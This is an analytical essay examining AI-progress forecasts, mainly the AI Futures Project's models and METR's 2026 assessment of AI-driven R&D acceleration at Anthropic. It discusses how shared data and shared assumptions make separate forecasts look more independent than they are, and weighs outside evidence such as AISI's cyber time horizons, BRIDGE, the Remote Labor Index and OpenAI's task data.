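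In the accelerating version of the model, the first doubling of the time horizon takes T months and each later one takes a fraction d of the time before it. The time for n doublings is

T × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is less than one, this never exceeds T / (1 − d), however large n gets. With the model's values of 4.5 months and 0.9, the limit is 45 months. With a March 2025 start, the model's time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, even without any help from AI in research.

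As titotal pointed out, that date depends little on how capable AI is at the start. From METR's figure of 15 minutes, AI takes 29 months to reach a time horizon of a month and a half. If METR's figure had been 15 nanoseconds, AI would need 36 more doublings, but they would add only about 15 months. If every doubling took the same time, they would add over 13 years.

The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not simply as time passes. This correction is reasonable, and it makes the forecast more sensitive to METR's measurements. If the true time horizon in March 2025 was 7.5 minutes, the original model would predict the milestone less than two months later, while the corrected version would add a five-month doubling at the start.

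The objection also applies only to the starting level. Every wait in the formula is proportional to the doubling time, T, so if METR's estimate of T is 20% too short, the wait is also 20% too short. The data still affect the forecast in an accelerating model, but mostly through the doubling time.

The group acknowledged that the case for acceleration is mainly theoretical. It called the recent speedup in METR's trend weak evidence and relied on two arguments. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings would never reach. Second, long tasks depend heavily on planning and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over between long tasks, so later doublings should come more easily. The group now thinks it should have given acceleration more than its original 45% chance.

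These arguments make it likely that growth will accelerate eventually, but forecasting the next few years requires estimating when and how sharply. Lifland tried to estimate d without looking at what his answers implied. He got 0.93 by comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, and 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and d stayed constant, the time horizon would become infinite after 64 months with 0.93 and after 15 with 0.7. For the new model he chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted METR's past data badly. The data ruled out some extreme values of d but were not enough to determine it. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* had the same problem, since its curves for steady and accelerating growth fitted about equally well.

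Running the model backwards was a better test of some of its other assumptions. When titotal did this, the model implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years. The cause was a mistake in how the code interpolated AI's effect on research speed between the present, when AI multiplied it by 1.1, and the superhuman coder, which would multiply it by 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code used a multiplier of about 3.1, but Lifland had intended about 1.9.

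Fixing that mistake delayed the median by nine months. With further corrections from titotal, another critic and the group itself, the median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. None of this change came from METR's measurements.

The later AI Futures Model is sensitive to the same assumption. METR warned in its note on the limits of time horizons that changing the model's equivalent of d could move the arrival of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. In Kokotajlo's December results, dropping acceleration delayed his model's date by five years, to 2034, but steady growth at the recent pace of one doubling every four months gave 2030. A faster measured trend could thus make up most of the delay. Kokotajlo was unsure, however, whether his other settings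 would still make sense without acceleration.

### Moving together and staying apart

Before the revision of early 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were a little over two years apart. Both then moved about a year and a half earlier, which left them two years apart. The new data and the new suite affected both forecasts, so an error in the data or the suite would have affected both as well. Seeing both dates move earlier is therefore roughly as informative as seeing one move. Their disagreement hardly changed because it came mostly from judgments they could not settle with METR's measurements. The gap between the forecasts is more informative than the shared shift, because it shows how far two people can differ when they work from the same measurements.

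Shared assumptions can also produce agreement that looks independent. In mid-2024, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2027 and Lifland's was 2035. By April 2025 their medians were 2028 and 2031, so the gap had narrowed from eight years to three. The AI Futures Project's history of these forecasts cites the AI 2027 timelines model as a reason for both changes. Kokotajlo came to expect AGI later because of the model's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, while early versions of the model produced earlier dates than Lifland had expected. Mistakes in the model made its dates too early, so Lifland may have moved his forecast too far and Kokotajlo may not have moved his far enough.

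Modelers also borrow assumptions from other groups. The AI Futures Project took many of its modelling choices from Davidson, so a mistake in how Davidson represented automated research could persist even in a model that used entirely different data. People who never look at a model can pick up its conclusions from the news. 80,000 Hours wrote in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the huge coverage of AI 2027 "definitely shifted the vibes" about timelines, along with bold predictions from the heads of AI companies. Someone who moved their forecast to an earlier date after reading the scenario would have adopted its assumptions without using any of METR's data.

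By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had three ways to estimate what an Automated Coder would require: time horizons, the speedup that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had chosen the numbers without working out the dates they implied, so the match is some evidence for his forecast. But all three methods use the same simulation of how compute and research advance. In the same update, the group corrected an approximation in that simulation that had begun to make dates too early. Such an error can move all three answers in the same direction, even though METR's tasks, programmers' reports and company revenue are separate measurements.

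## One report on Anthropic and the forecasts that followed

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, less than three months after its August forecast, the AI Futures Project moved its dates again and named METR's report as the biggest single influence. Several other people also changed their forecasts that month because of the report.

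These forecasts depend on a chain of evidence, so an error early in the chain affects everything after it. Epoch AI devised a way to combine many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic built a similar internal index. METR used that index and a lot of confidential data to judge how fast Anthropic was progressing. Forecasters then based their dates on METR's judgment.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

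METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

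Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025.

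Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. It also removed the evidence that ruled out training compute. METR was allowed to list what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can check the rise in benchmark scores because METR published the curve, but they mostly have to trust METR for the 80%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

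METR disclosed some reasons for caution about its position. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

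The redacted public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold, but in the full private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the full version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

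### How a change of slope becomes an acceleration

Most of the tests in Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, have clear goals and checkable answers. The index can include models that Anthropic never released. To put them on the same timeline as public models, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

METR found that the scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterward, or 1.9 times as fast. This ratio doesn't depend on the scores' arbitrary units, because multiplying every score by ten would make both rates ten times higher.

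An uneven scale would affect the estimated speedup. If a point near the top of the index represented half as much improvement as a point lower down, a company progressing at a constant pace would seem to double its speed. How much improvement each point represents depends partly on what the analyst assumes about the distribution of task difficulty. Under other assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out this uncertainty and covers only the error in each model's score. Bot Mutiny adds that the newest models are getting close to full marks on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes their scores harder to tell apart.

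The ratio also depends on which models the analyst includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that Anthropic had earlier reported ratios of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 with a Haiku model. Adding more internal models raised the ratio to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks that, with public models alone, someone could still have argued that Anthropic made one jump when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and otherwise kept its old pace.

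The internal models make a jump alone unlikely, but a jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both and found a good fit when the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one. If that is right, the 1.9 figure includes a one-off gain from making models bigger, and a forecaster who extends it into 2027 assumes that gain will recur.

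When METR included other developers' models, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggested that its data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be too low. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the answer makes a large difference to a forecast.

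### The forecast of 10 November

Lifland and colleagues put the part of the speedup that came from AI at 1.7, leaving out the rest because only AI's part could compound. METR's figures lead to the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate includes an extra 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, which makes AI's part of the speedup about 1.7. If the total speedup were 1.4, AI's part would be about 1.3, and if the total were 3, it would be 2.6.

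A speedup of 1.7 was much larger than the forecasters had expected. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. When they reproduced AI 2027's trends in the model, the speedup from AI did not reach 1.7 until around April 2027, so if METR was right, Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario.

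In August, Kokotajlo's model had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They used six methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
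| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR | February 2027 | METR's estimate of AI's contribution |
| Extending the recent growth in research judgment | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress, from METR's report |
| Extending the speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Capability scores, with staff reports for the later date |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does |
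| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | An assumption that AI research can accelerate itself without more compute |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 | Anthropic employees' own estimates |

The earliest date depends most heavily on METR. The forecasters got it by running their existing model with many combinations of settings and keeping the runs in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November. When they also required the contribution to be only 1.2 in May, the dates were later because those runs had slower growth. Very few of the original runs reached 1.7, so the February median comes from an unusual minority of them.

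This procedure treats a guess by METR as an observation. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of producing a report like this one if AI's contribution were at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it were smaller. Someone who previously gave a speedup that large a 4% chance should now give it 25%, and someone who gave it 20% should now give it 67%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their old model had been wrong, which is reasonable after a surprise of that size, but they could not establish why from their preliminary analysis.

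The method based on staff reports gives the latest date, is the furthest from METR's estimate and has the weakest data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The October figures came from informal polls in which employees clicked emoji on Slack. On average, they thought the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

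Some errors would affect only some of the methods. Employees' enthusiasm can't raise a benchmark score, and an uneven capability scale can't affect how many tasks Anthropic has handed to AI. But all the recent measurements behind the dates concern one company during roughly one year, and the same forecasters decided what a Superhuman AI Researcher would need. If the errors in the six dates had a correlation of 0.5, the dates would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent forecasts. At 0.8, they would provide only as much as 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation, though 0.5 seems low for methods with this much in common.

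### What other forecasters made of it

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years and inferred that Anthropic's researchers were working about ten times faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

In this argument, AI doesn't directly increase training compute, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. They must improve three times as fast if they supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra used a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments, and if the two are equally important, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speedup then needs four to nine times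 the labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster.

That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra thought the two lined up "surprisingly well". The match depends on the overall speedup. If AI had made total progress only 1.3 times as fast, and algorithms accounted for half of that progress, the same steps would require about 2.6 times the labour before the allowance for harder ideas. Both numbers come from the same METR report, so their agreement is evidence only if the staff's estimates are at least somewhat reliable on their own.

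Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguished two conclusions that people were treating as one. Davidson now thought full automation of AI research was much closer, but moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself faster and faster. An explosion requires that better AI provides more research labour, that this labour speeds up research even if compute doesn't grow faster, and that the research produces enough further improvement. Davidson thought METR's report strongly supported the first step. The second remained doubtful because a shortage of compute could still hold research back later.

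Mowshowitz was less surprised. He had already expected something similar based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying, and noted that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's figure of 1.9 is far above that range. Its figure of 1.4 for all developers would be only just above the range if 80% of the increase were credited to AI.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that people were reacting too strongly to the exact points on one graph. The post also covers new forecasts from Paul Christiano, who saw a risk of AI takeover within a year, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030.

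Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's remark that this was "lining up with other methods". One of those methods, in Lifland and colleagues' update, was an extrapolation of the same figures, so Todd's agreement with it came mostly from repeating a calculation.

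METR's caveats also weakened as others repeated its findings. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI and stressed the uncertainty. Cotra wrote that AI was probably the large majority of the reason. By 19 November, Linch (2026) was writing in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR believed almost all of the acceleration came from AI. A reader of all three might have thought the evidence had strengthened, though only the wording had changed.

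### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The best objections used data from other companies. In November, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, that the 2024 speedup in Epoch's public index had come mostly from OpenAI. At the time of the speedup, OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change then. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in public scores, though the data are sparse.

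Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, and AI's help may have mattered much less than METR thought. This independently supports METR's finding that Anthropic sped up, but also casts doubt on METR's explanation. METR's private evidence about the causes may answer this objection, but Anthropic redacted too much of it for outsiders to tell.

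If nostalgebraist is right, the forecast that filters for a 1.7-fold contribution from AI loses its main support. The simple extension of research judgment would be less affected, because it assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. It still puts the milestone in 2027.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed sceptical reply. It also marks a change of mind, since Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Its main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without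 any extra help from AI.

This also weakens part of Davidson's argument. Davidson thought METR's report had refuted the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because progress had doubled while only labour had accelerated. If experimental compute accelerated too, the doubling doesn't show what extra labour can do alone.

Tadepalli also found the staff's estimates implausible. By the same kind of calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's survey of its own researchers implied a speedup of about 1.3, which in Greenblatt's model would raise overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Multiplying this by the effect of extra experiments gives a bit less than 1.4, well below METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic but close to its figure for all developers. Tadepalli thinks AI's true contribution was somewhat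 larger than the survey implies.

Tadepalli's third piece of outside evidence concerns Google DeepMind. Its public models had largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's by November, even though its figures on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Catching up this way would be odd if help from AI had become decisive. This evidence is weaker than the survey, because Anthropic may still have a large lead in models it hasn't released.

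Revenue, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, had given Todd an earlier reason to suspect an acceleration. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so here too the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it.

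On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues added evidence from METR's own tests of public models. They concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. This conclusion fits METR's report on Anthropic, but testing a finished model can't show how much AI helped to build it.

The report also left some old disagreements unresolved. Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil on 27 November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave around 20%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was still 2040.

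### When one source justifies a large change

Although the November forecasts share a source, forecasters were right to change their dates together if METR had learned something important about the world's leading AI companies.

METR also had more evidence than the index. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared measurements from the main stages of training, compute figures for different kinds of work, its own analyses of AI's contribution, and forecasts for a future model. METR could compare the index with this evidence, so an error in the index would not necessarily have misled it. Its review of Anthropic's claims seems to meet Goldman's condition for a useful second opinion, which is that the second person would probably notice if the first were wrong. The condition applies much less to people who read only the published version.

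Anthropic produced nearly all of the private evidence and could decide what to provide, and METR cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he had access to the same internal evidence, so his agreement adds little independent support for them.

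Someone who trusts METR should therefore have changed their forecast substantially on 5 November. The AI Futures Project's new dates, which came five days later, justified a further change only if the forecasters had worked out consequences that person had missed, or if the staff reports and automation figures added something METR hadn't already taken into account.

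## Checks from data gathered in other ways

The November forecasts relied heavily on one company's records and one assessor's reading of them. Other groups have measured AI with their own tasks, human workers or accounts, and their results offer a way to test METR's and Epoch AI's figures. Most of these groups still share something with METR or Epoch.

### What makes a source separate

A second source can expose an error only if it doesn't share the cause of that error. Two measurements of AI can share an error if they are made by the same people or use the same tasks, human baselines, statistical scale, funding for access, or AI models. Access matters because a company that provides its models or records can later withdraw them. The choice of models matters because two groups that test the same models on gradable problems may both overestimate what those models can do at work.

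A source doesn't have to differ in all six to be useful. A second group should time new people on the same tasks to check whether METR's human times are too long, because if the tasks also changed, they could explain any difference in times. The group should pick its own tasks if it wants to check whether METR chose unusual ones.

### One date from three methods

Kokotajlo said in August 2026 that his three methods had agreed "independently", a claim worth checking in detail. The methods used time horizons, revenue and what the AI Futures Project calls coding uplift (the speedup AI gives programmers).

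An uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus one. If today's uplift is u, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and u − 1 doubles every d months, then

months to the milestone = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These guesses put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. The full model also lets growth speed up as AI takes over more of the work, and Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027.

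Today's uplift is uncertain. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them had been less willing to take part. Kokotajlo therefore took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put the uplift at 4 on average. The formula gives 44 months with a starting uplift of 1.04 and 13 months with a starting uplift of 4.

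The forecasters estimated the doubling time from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, seven months apart. The first covered about 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the forecasters compared its median uplift of 1.25 with the geometric mean of 4 from the second survey, in April. Taken at face value, these figures imply that uplift minus one doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model on which the April answers were based, was above the long-term trend on Anthropic's version of the ECI. An index like Epoch's therefore affects the uplift method too.

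Staff can also misjudge their own speed. Kwa recounts an earlier METR experiment in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. To avoid relying on opinions, Kwa used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work, the researcher would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive overall under a standard economic model. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because some of the extra code is probably padding or barely useful.

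That estimate hardly changes under different assumptions about how well extra code can replace a researcher's other work. The AI Futures Project needs the speedup on coding alone, which ranges from about 4 to 23 under the assumptions Kwa finds plausible. Company records are therefore more informative about researchers' total output than about coding uplift.

For the revenue method, the forecasters fitted a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to its ECI score and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

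Staff surveys, company accounts and METR's tests are separate measurements, but the three methods based on them all use the same simulation. Halstead noted that nobody had updated the simulation's input series since December. If future growth in effective compute were 20% lower than simulated, measured on a log scale, a 15-month wait would become 19 months under all three methods.

All three methods also use METR's measurements, directly or indirectly. The measurements are the main input to the time-horizon method, provide the lower bound on uplift, and are one of the benchmarks in the ECI, which the revenue method uses. The last two links are weak, and neither alone could explain the agreement.

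Sharing a forecaster probably makes forecasts more alike than sharing a dataset does. Kokotajlo's three methods gave him about the same date, but his final median and Lifland's were 26 months apart, even though Lifland used the same methods. Some of that gap comes from Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes in the model, but switching datasets still seems to have moved the date less than switching forecasters did.

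The forecasters admitted that they might be biased towards their existing views. They also reported one exception to their rule of setting parameters before looking at results. Lifland had seen the dates from the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

Kokotajlo also saw a "convergence" with a fourth estimate. AI 2027 put its Automated Coder 21 months after April 2025. He judged that AI was advancing at about 75% of the scenario's pace, so he stretched the 21 months to 28, which gave mid-2027. At 60% of the pace, the date would be early 2028. This estimate rests mostly on the scenario's own date, which he had helped to choose.

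The agreement among the three extrapolations is some evidence that none of them contains a large error that the others don't share. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the three together would provide as much information as 1.5 independent forecasts.

### Measurements by other groups

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the closest thing to a second set of time horizons. The tasks in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

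In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period. AISI's own figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Its results agree with METR's on pace as well as direction, even though it used different staff, tasks and human experts. This is the strongest outside support for METR's recent doubling time.

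The agreement is recent, however. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Lowering that estimate to 4.7 months brings a milestone 7.4 doublings away forward by two years, while the remaining gap between AISI and METR changes the date by less than four months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

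Like METR, AISI ran short of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI removed the limit, success rates became too high to calculate a time horizon.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) calibrated its time horizons to METR's human times, although it described its doubling time of about six months as "independent validation" of METR's trend. It first estimated each task's difficulty from which models could solve it, using METR's 170 original tasks and several other benchmarks. It then fitted a line between the difficulty of METR's tasks and the logarithm of METR's human times, and used that line to convert difficulty into hours for tasks from the other benchmarks. On this line, each additional unit of difficulty multiplied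 the human time by about 2.26.

If all of METR's times were twice as long as they should be, the *BRIDGE* time horizons would be too. If METR had overestimated the times for its longest tasks and the true multiplier were 2, the same growth in ability would give a doubling time of seven months instead of six. The six-month result is also closer to METR's original estimate of seven months than to its recent estimate of four.

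*BRIDGE* contains one useful outside check. Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, records how long the first solver took on each problem. The method's predictions came within a factor of two of that time for 92.3% of the problems Liu and colleagues tested. METR's hours therefore seem to carry over to at least one other kind of work. The test is imperfect because the first solver in a competition is faster than a typical professional, and because the researchers left out problems that no model had solved.

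The Remote Labor Index shares much less with METR. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 the following July, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model in November.

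This rise from 6 projects to 99 in about a year supports the direction of METR's and Epoch's results. The pace is harder to compare. The July tests used stronger agent software than the earlier ones, so better models don't account for the whole increase. The November figure also depends on one model, since the others in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

This projection uses the odds of success because they have no upper limit, unlike a percentage. If the odds kept growing at their average rate since October 2025, the best score would pass 90% in late summer 2027. Forecasters could use that date to estimate when they will need a harder benchmark, but not when an AI company could do without its programmers.

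OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers actually gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated success rates without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these rates into rough 50% time horizons if we assume the two bands have midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting each month separately gives about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. Assuming the same slope in both months shortens the doubling time to three and a half months. OpenAI's figures therefore imply growth at roughly METR's pace, but the time horizons are much shorter. METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about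 a working week, some 18 times the October estimate.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The true pace was faster than measured if they began handing over harder work, and slower if they learned which jobs suit agents. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI's measurements aren't fully independent of Epoch's either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI had earlier sorted its agents' work with a framework Epoch developed. The November report also has a section on an "OpenAI ECI".

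Ryan Greenblatt found a gap in the opposite direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that in early 2026, time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas were about 20 times longer than those METR measured. He had expected them to be four times longer. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep fixing its work until the tests pass. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, Greenblatt thought time horizons were two or three times shorter than METR's. Time horizons on the two kinds of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling. These are one person's estimates, based partly on trials with his own agent software and partly on results that METR and Epoch had not yet published.

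The table compares each source with METR on the six criteria:

| Source | Measurer | Tasks | Human baseline | Scale | Funding or access | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate | Separate | Separate; over a third timed | Time horizon, like METR's | UK government; early access from companies | Mostly the same |
| Liu and colleagues | Separate | Partly METR's | METR's | Converted to METR's hours | Academic grants, including one from Google | Mostly the same |
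| Remote Labor Index | Separate | Separate | Separate; professionals' finished work | Share of projects | Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs | Mostly the same |
| OpenAI | Separate | Separate | Separate estimates | Success rate by task length | OpenAI itself | OpenAI's only |
| Redwood Research | Separate | Mostly separate | Greenblatt's estimates | Time horizon, like METR's | Publicly available models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's |

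The last column is the weakest because all five sources depend on models from a few leading companies, so a habit those companies share could distort several results at once. Training on problems that can be graded automatically is less likely to distort the Remote Labor Index, because people judge the work.

### From direction to dates

Epoch AI's own index, the ECI, gives a pace close to METR's. Epoch finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that is one doubling every 4.3 months. But Epoch got the five-point conversion by comparing ECI scores with METR's time horizons, so the two paces match partly because of how the conversion was made.

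In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that several measures had accelerated, but warned that work whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. None of the outside measurements above gives a trend for choosing research directions, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to do.

A measurement helps to date a milestone when forecasters who disagree about the date would have predicted different numbers. Agreement that AI is improving hardly helps, because people who expect full automation in 2028 and people who expect it in 2040 both predict improvement. Suppose a reader thinks the two dates are equally likely, and that a benchmark score had a 99% chance of rising if 2028 is right and a 95% chance if 2040 is. Seeing the score rise lifts the probability of 2028 from 50% to 51%. If a rise as large as the one observed had a 30% chance under the 2028 date and a 10% chance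 under the 2040 date, the probability of 2028 would instead rise from 50% to 75%.

Even strong evidence of how fast AI is improving doesn't show how far it has to go. AISI cautions that its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well AI would do against defended systems.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work. Time horizons and ECI scores don't measure such changes, which leaves another gap in the data. If they are right, a forecast of AI's effect on jobs could be years too early even if METR and Epoch measured ability perfectly.

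Their argument is weaker against forecasts about AI companies themselves, which adopt new tools quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, though costlier models may explain some of the increase. The argument does complicate the revenue method, because revenue rises when more customers start paying, even if the models stay the same, and a forecaster could mistake wider adoption for greater ability. The AI Futures Project allowed for this kind of problem only by judgment, using growth of five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

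### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for forecasters to publish a list of inputs. The list would include each dataset and its version, how the forecast uses it, and whose opinions the forecaster deferred to. This might take a day for a quantitative model, because the modelers already have the numbers. Kokotajlo's notes on coding uplift are close to such a list. People who forecast by judgment could name their sources but probably couldn't say how much each one influenced their forecast. The list can also include confidential evidence, as METR showed in its assessment of Anthropic.

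Modelers can also rerun a forecast without one dataset. The AI Futures Project's website already lets readers switch between its three methods. Finding a replacement for the missing data takes the most work, and the group needed until August to add its second and third methods. The three methods also share a simulation, so a full test would need a second one.

*BRIDGE* would be easier to rerun because its code is public. Someone could calibrate it to Cybench's solving times instead of METR's and check whether the doubling time is still six months.

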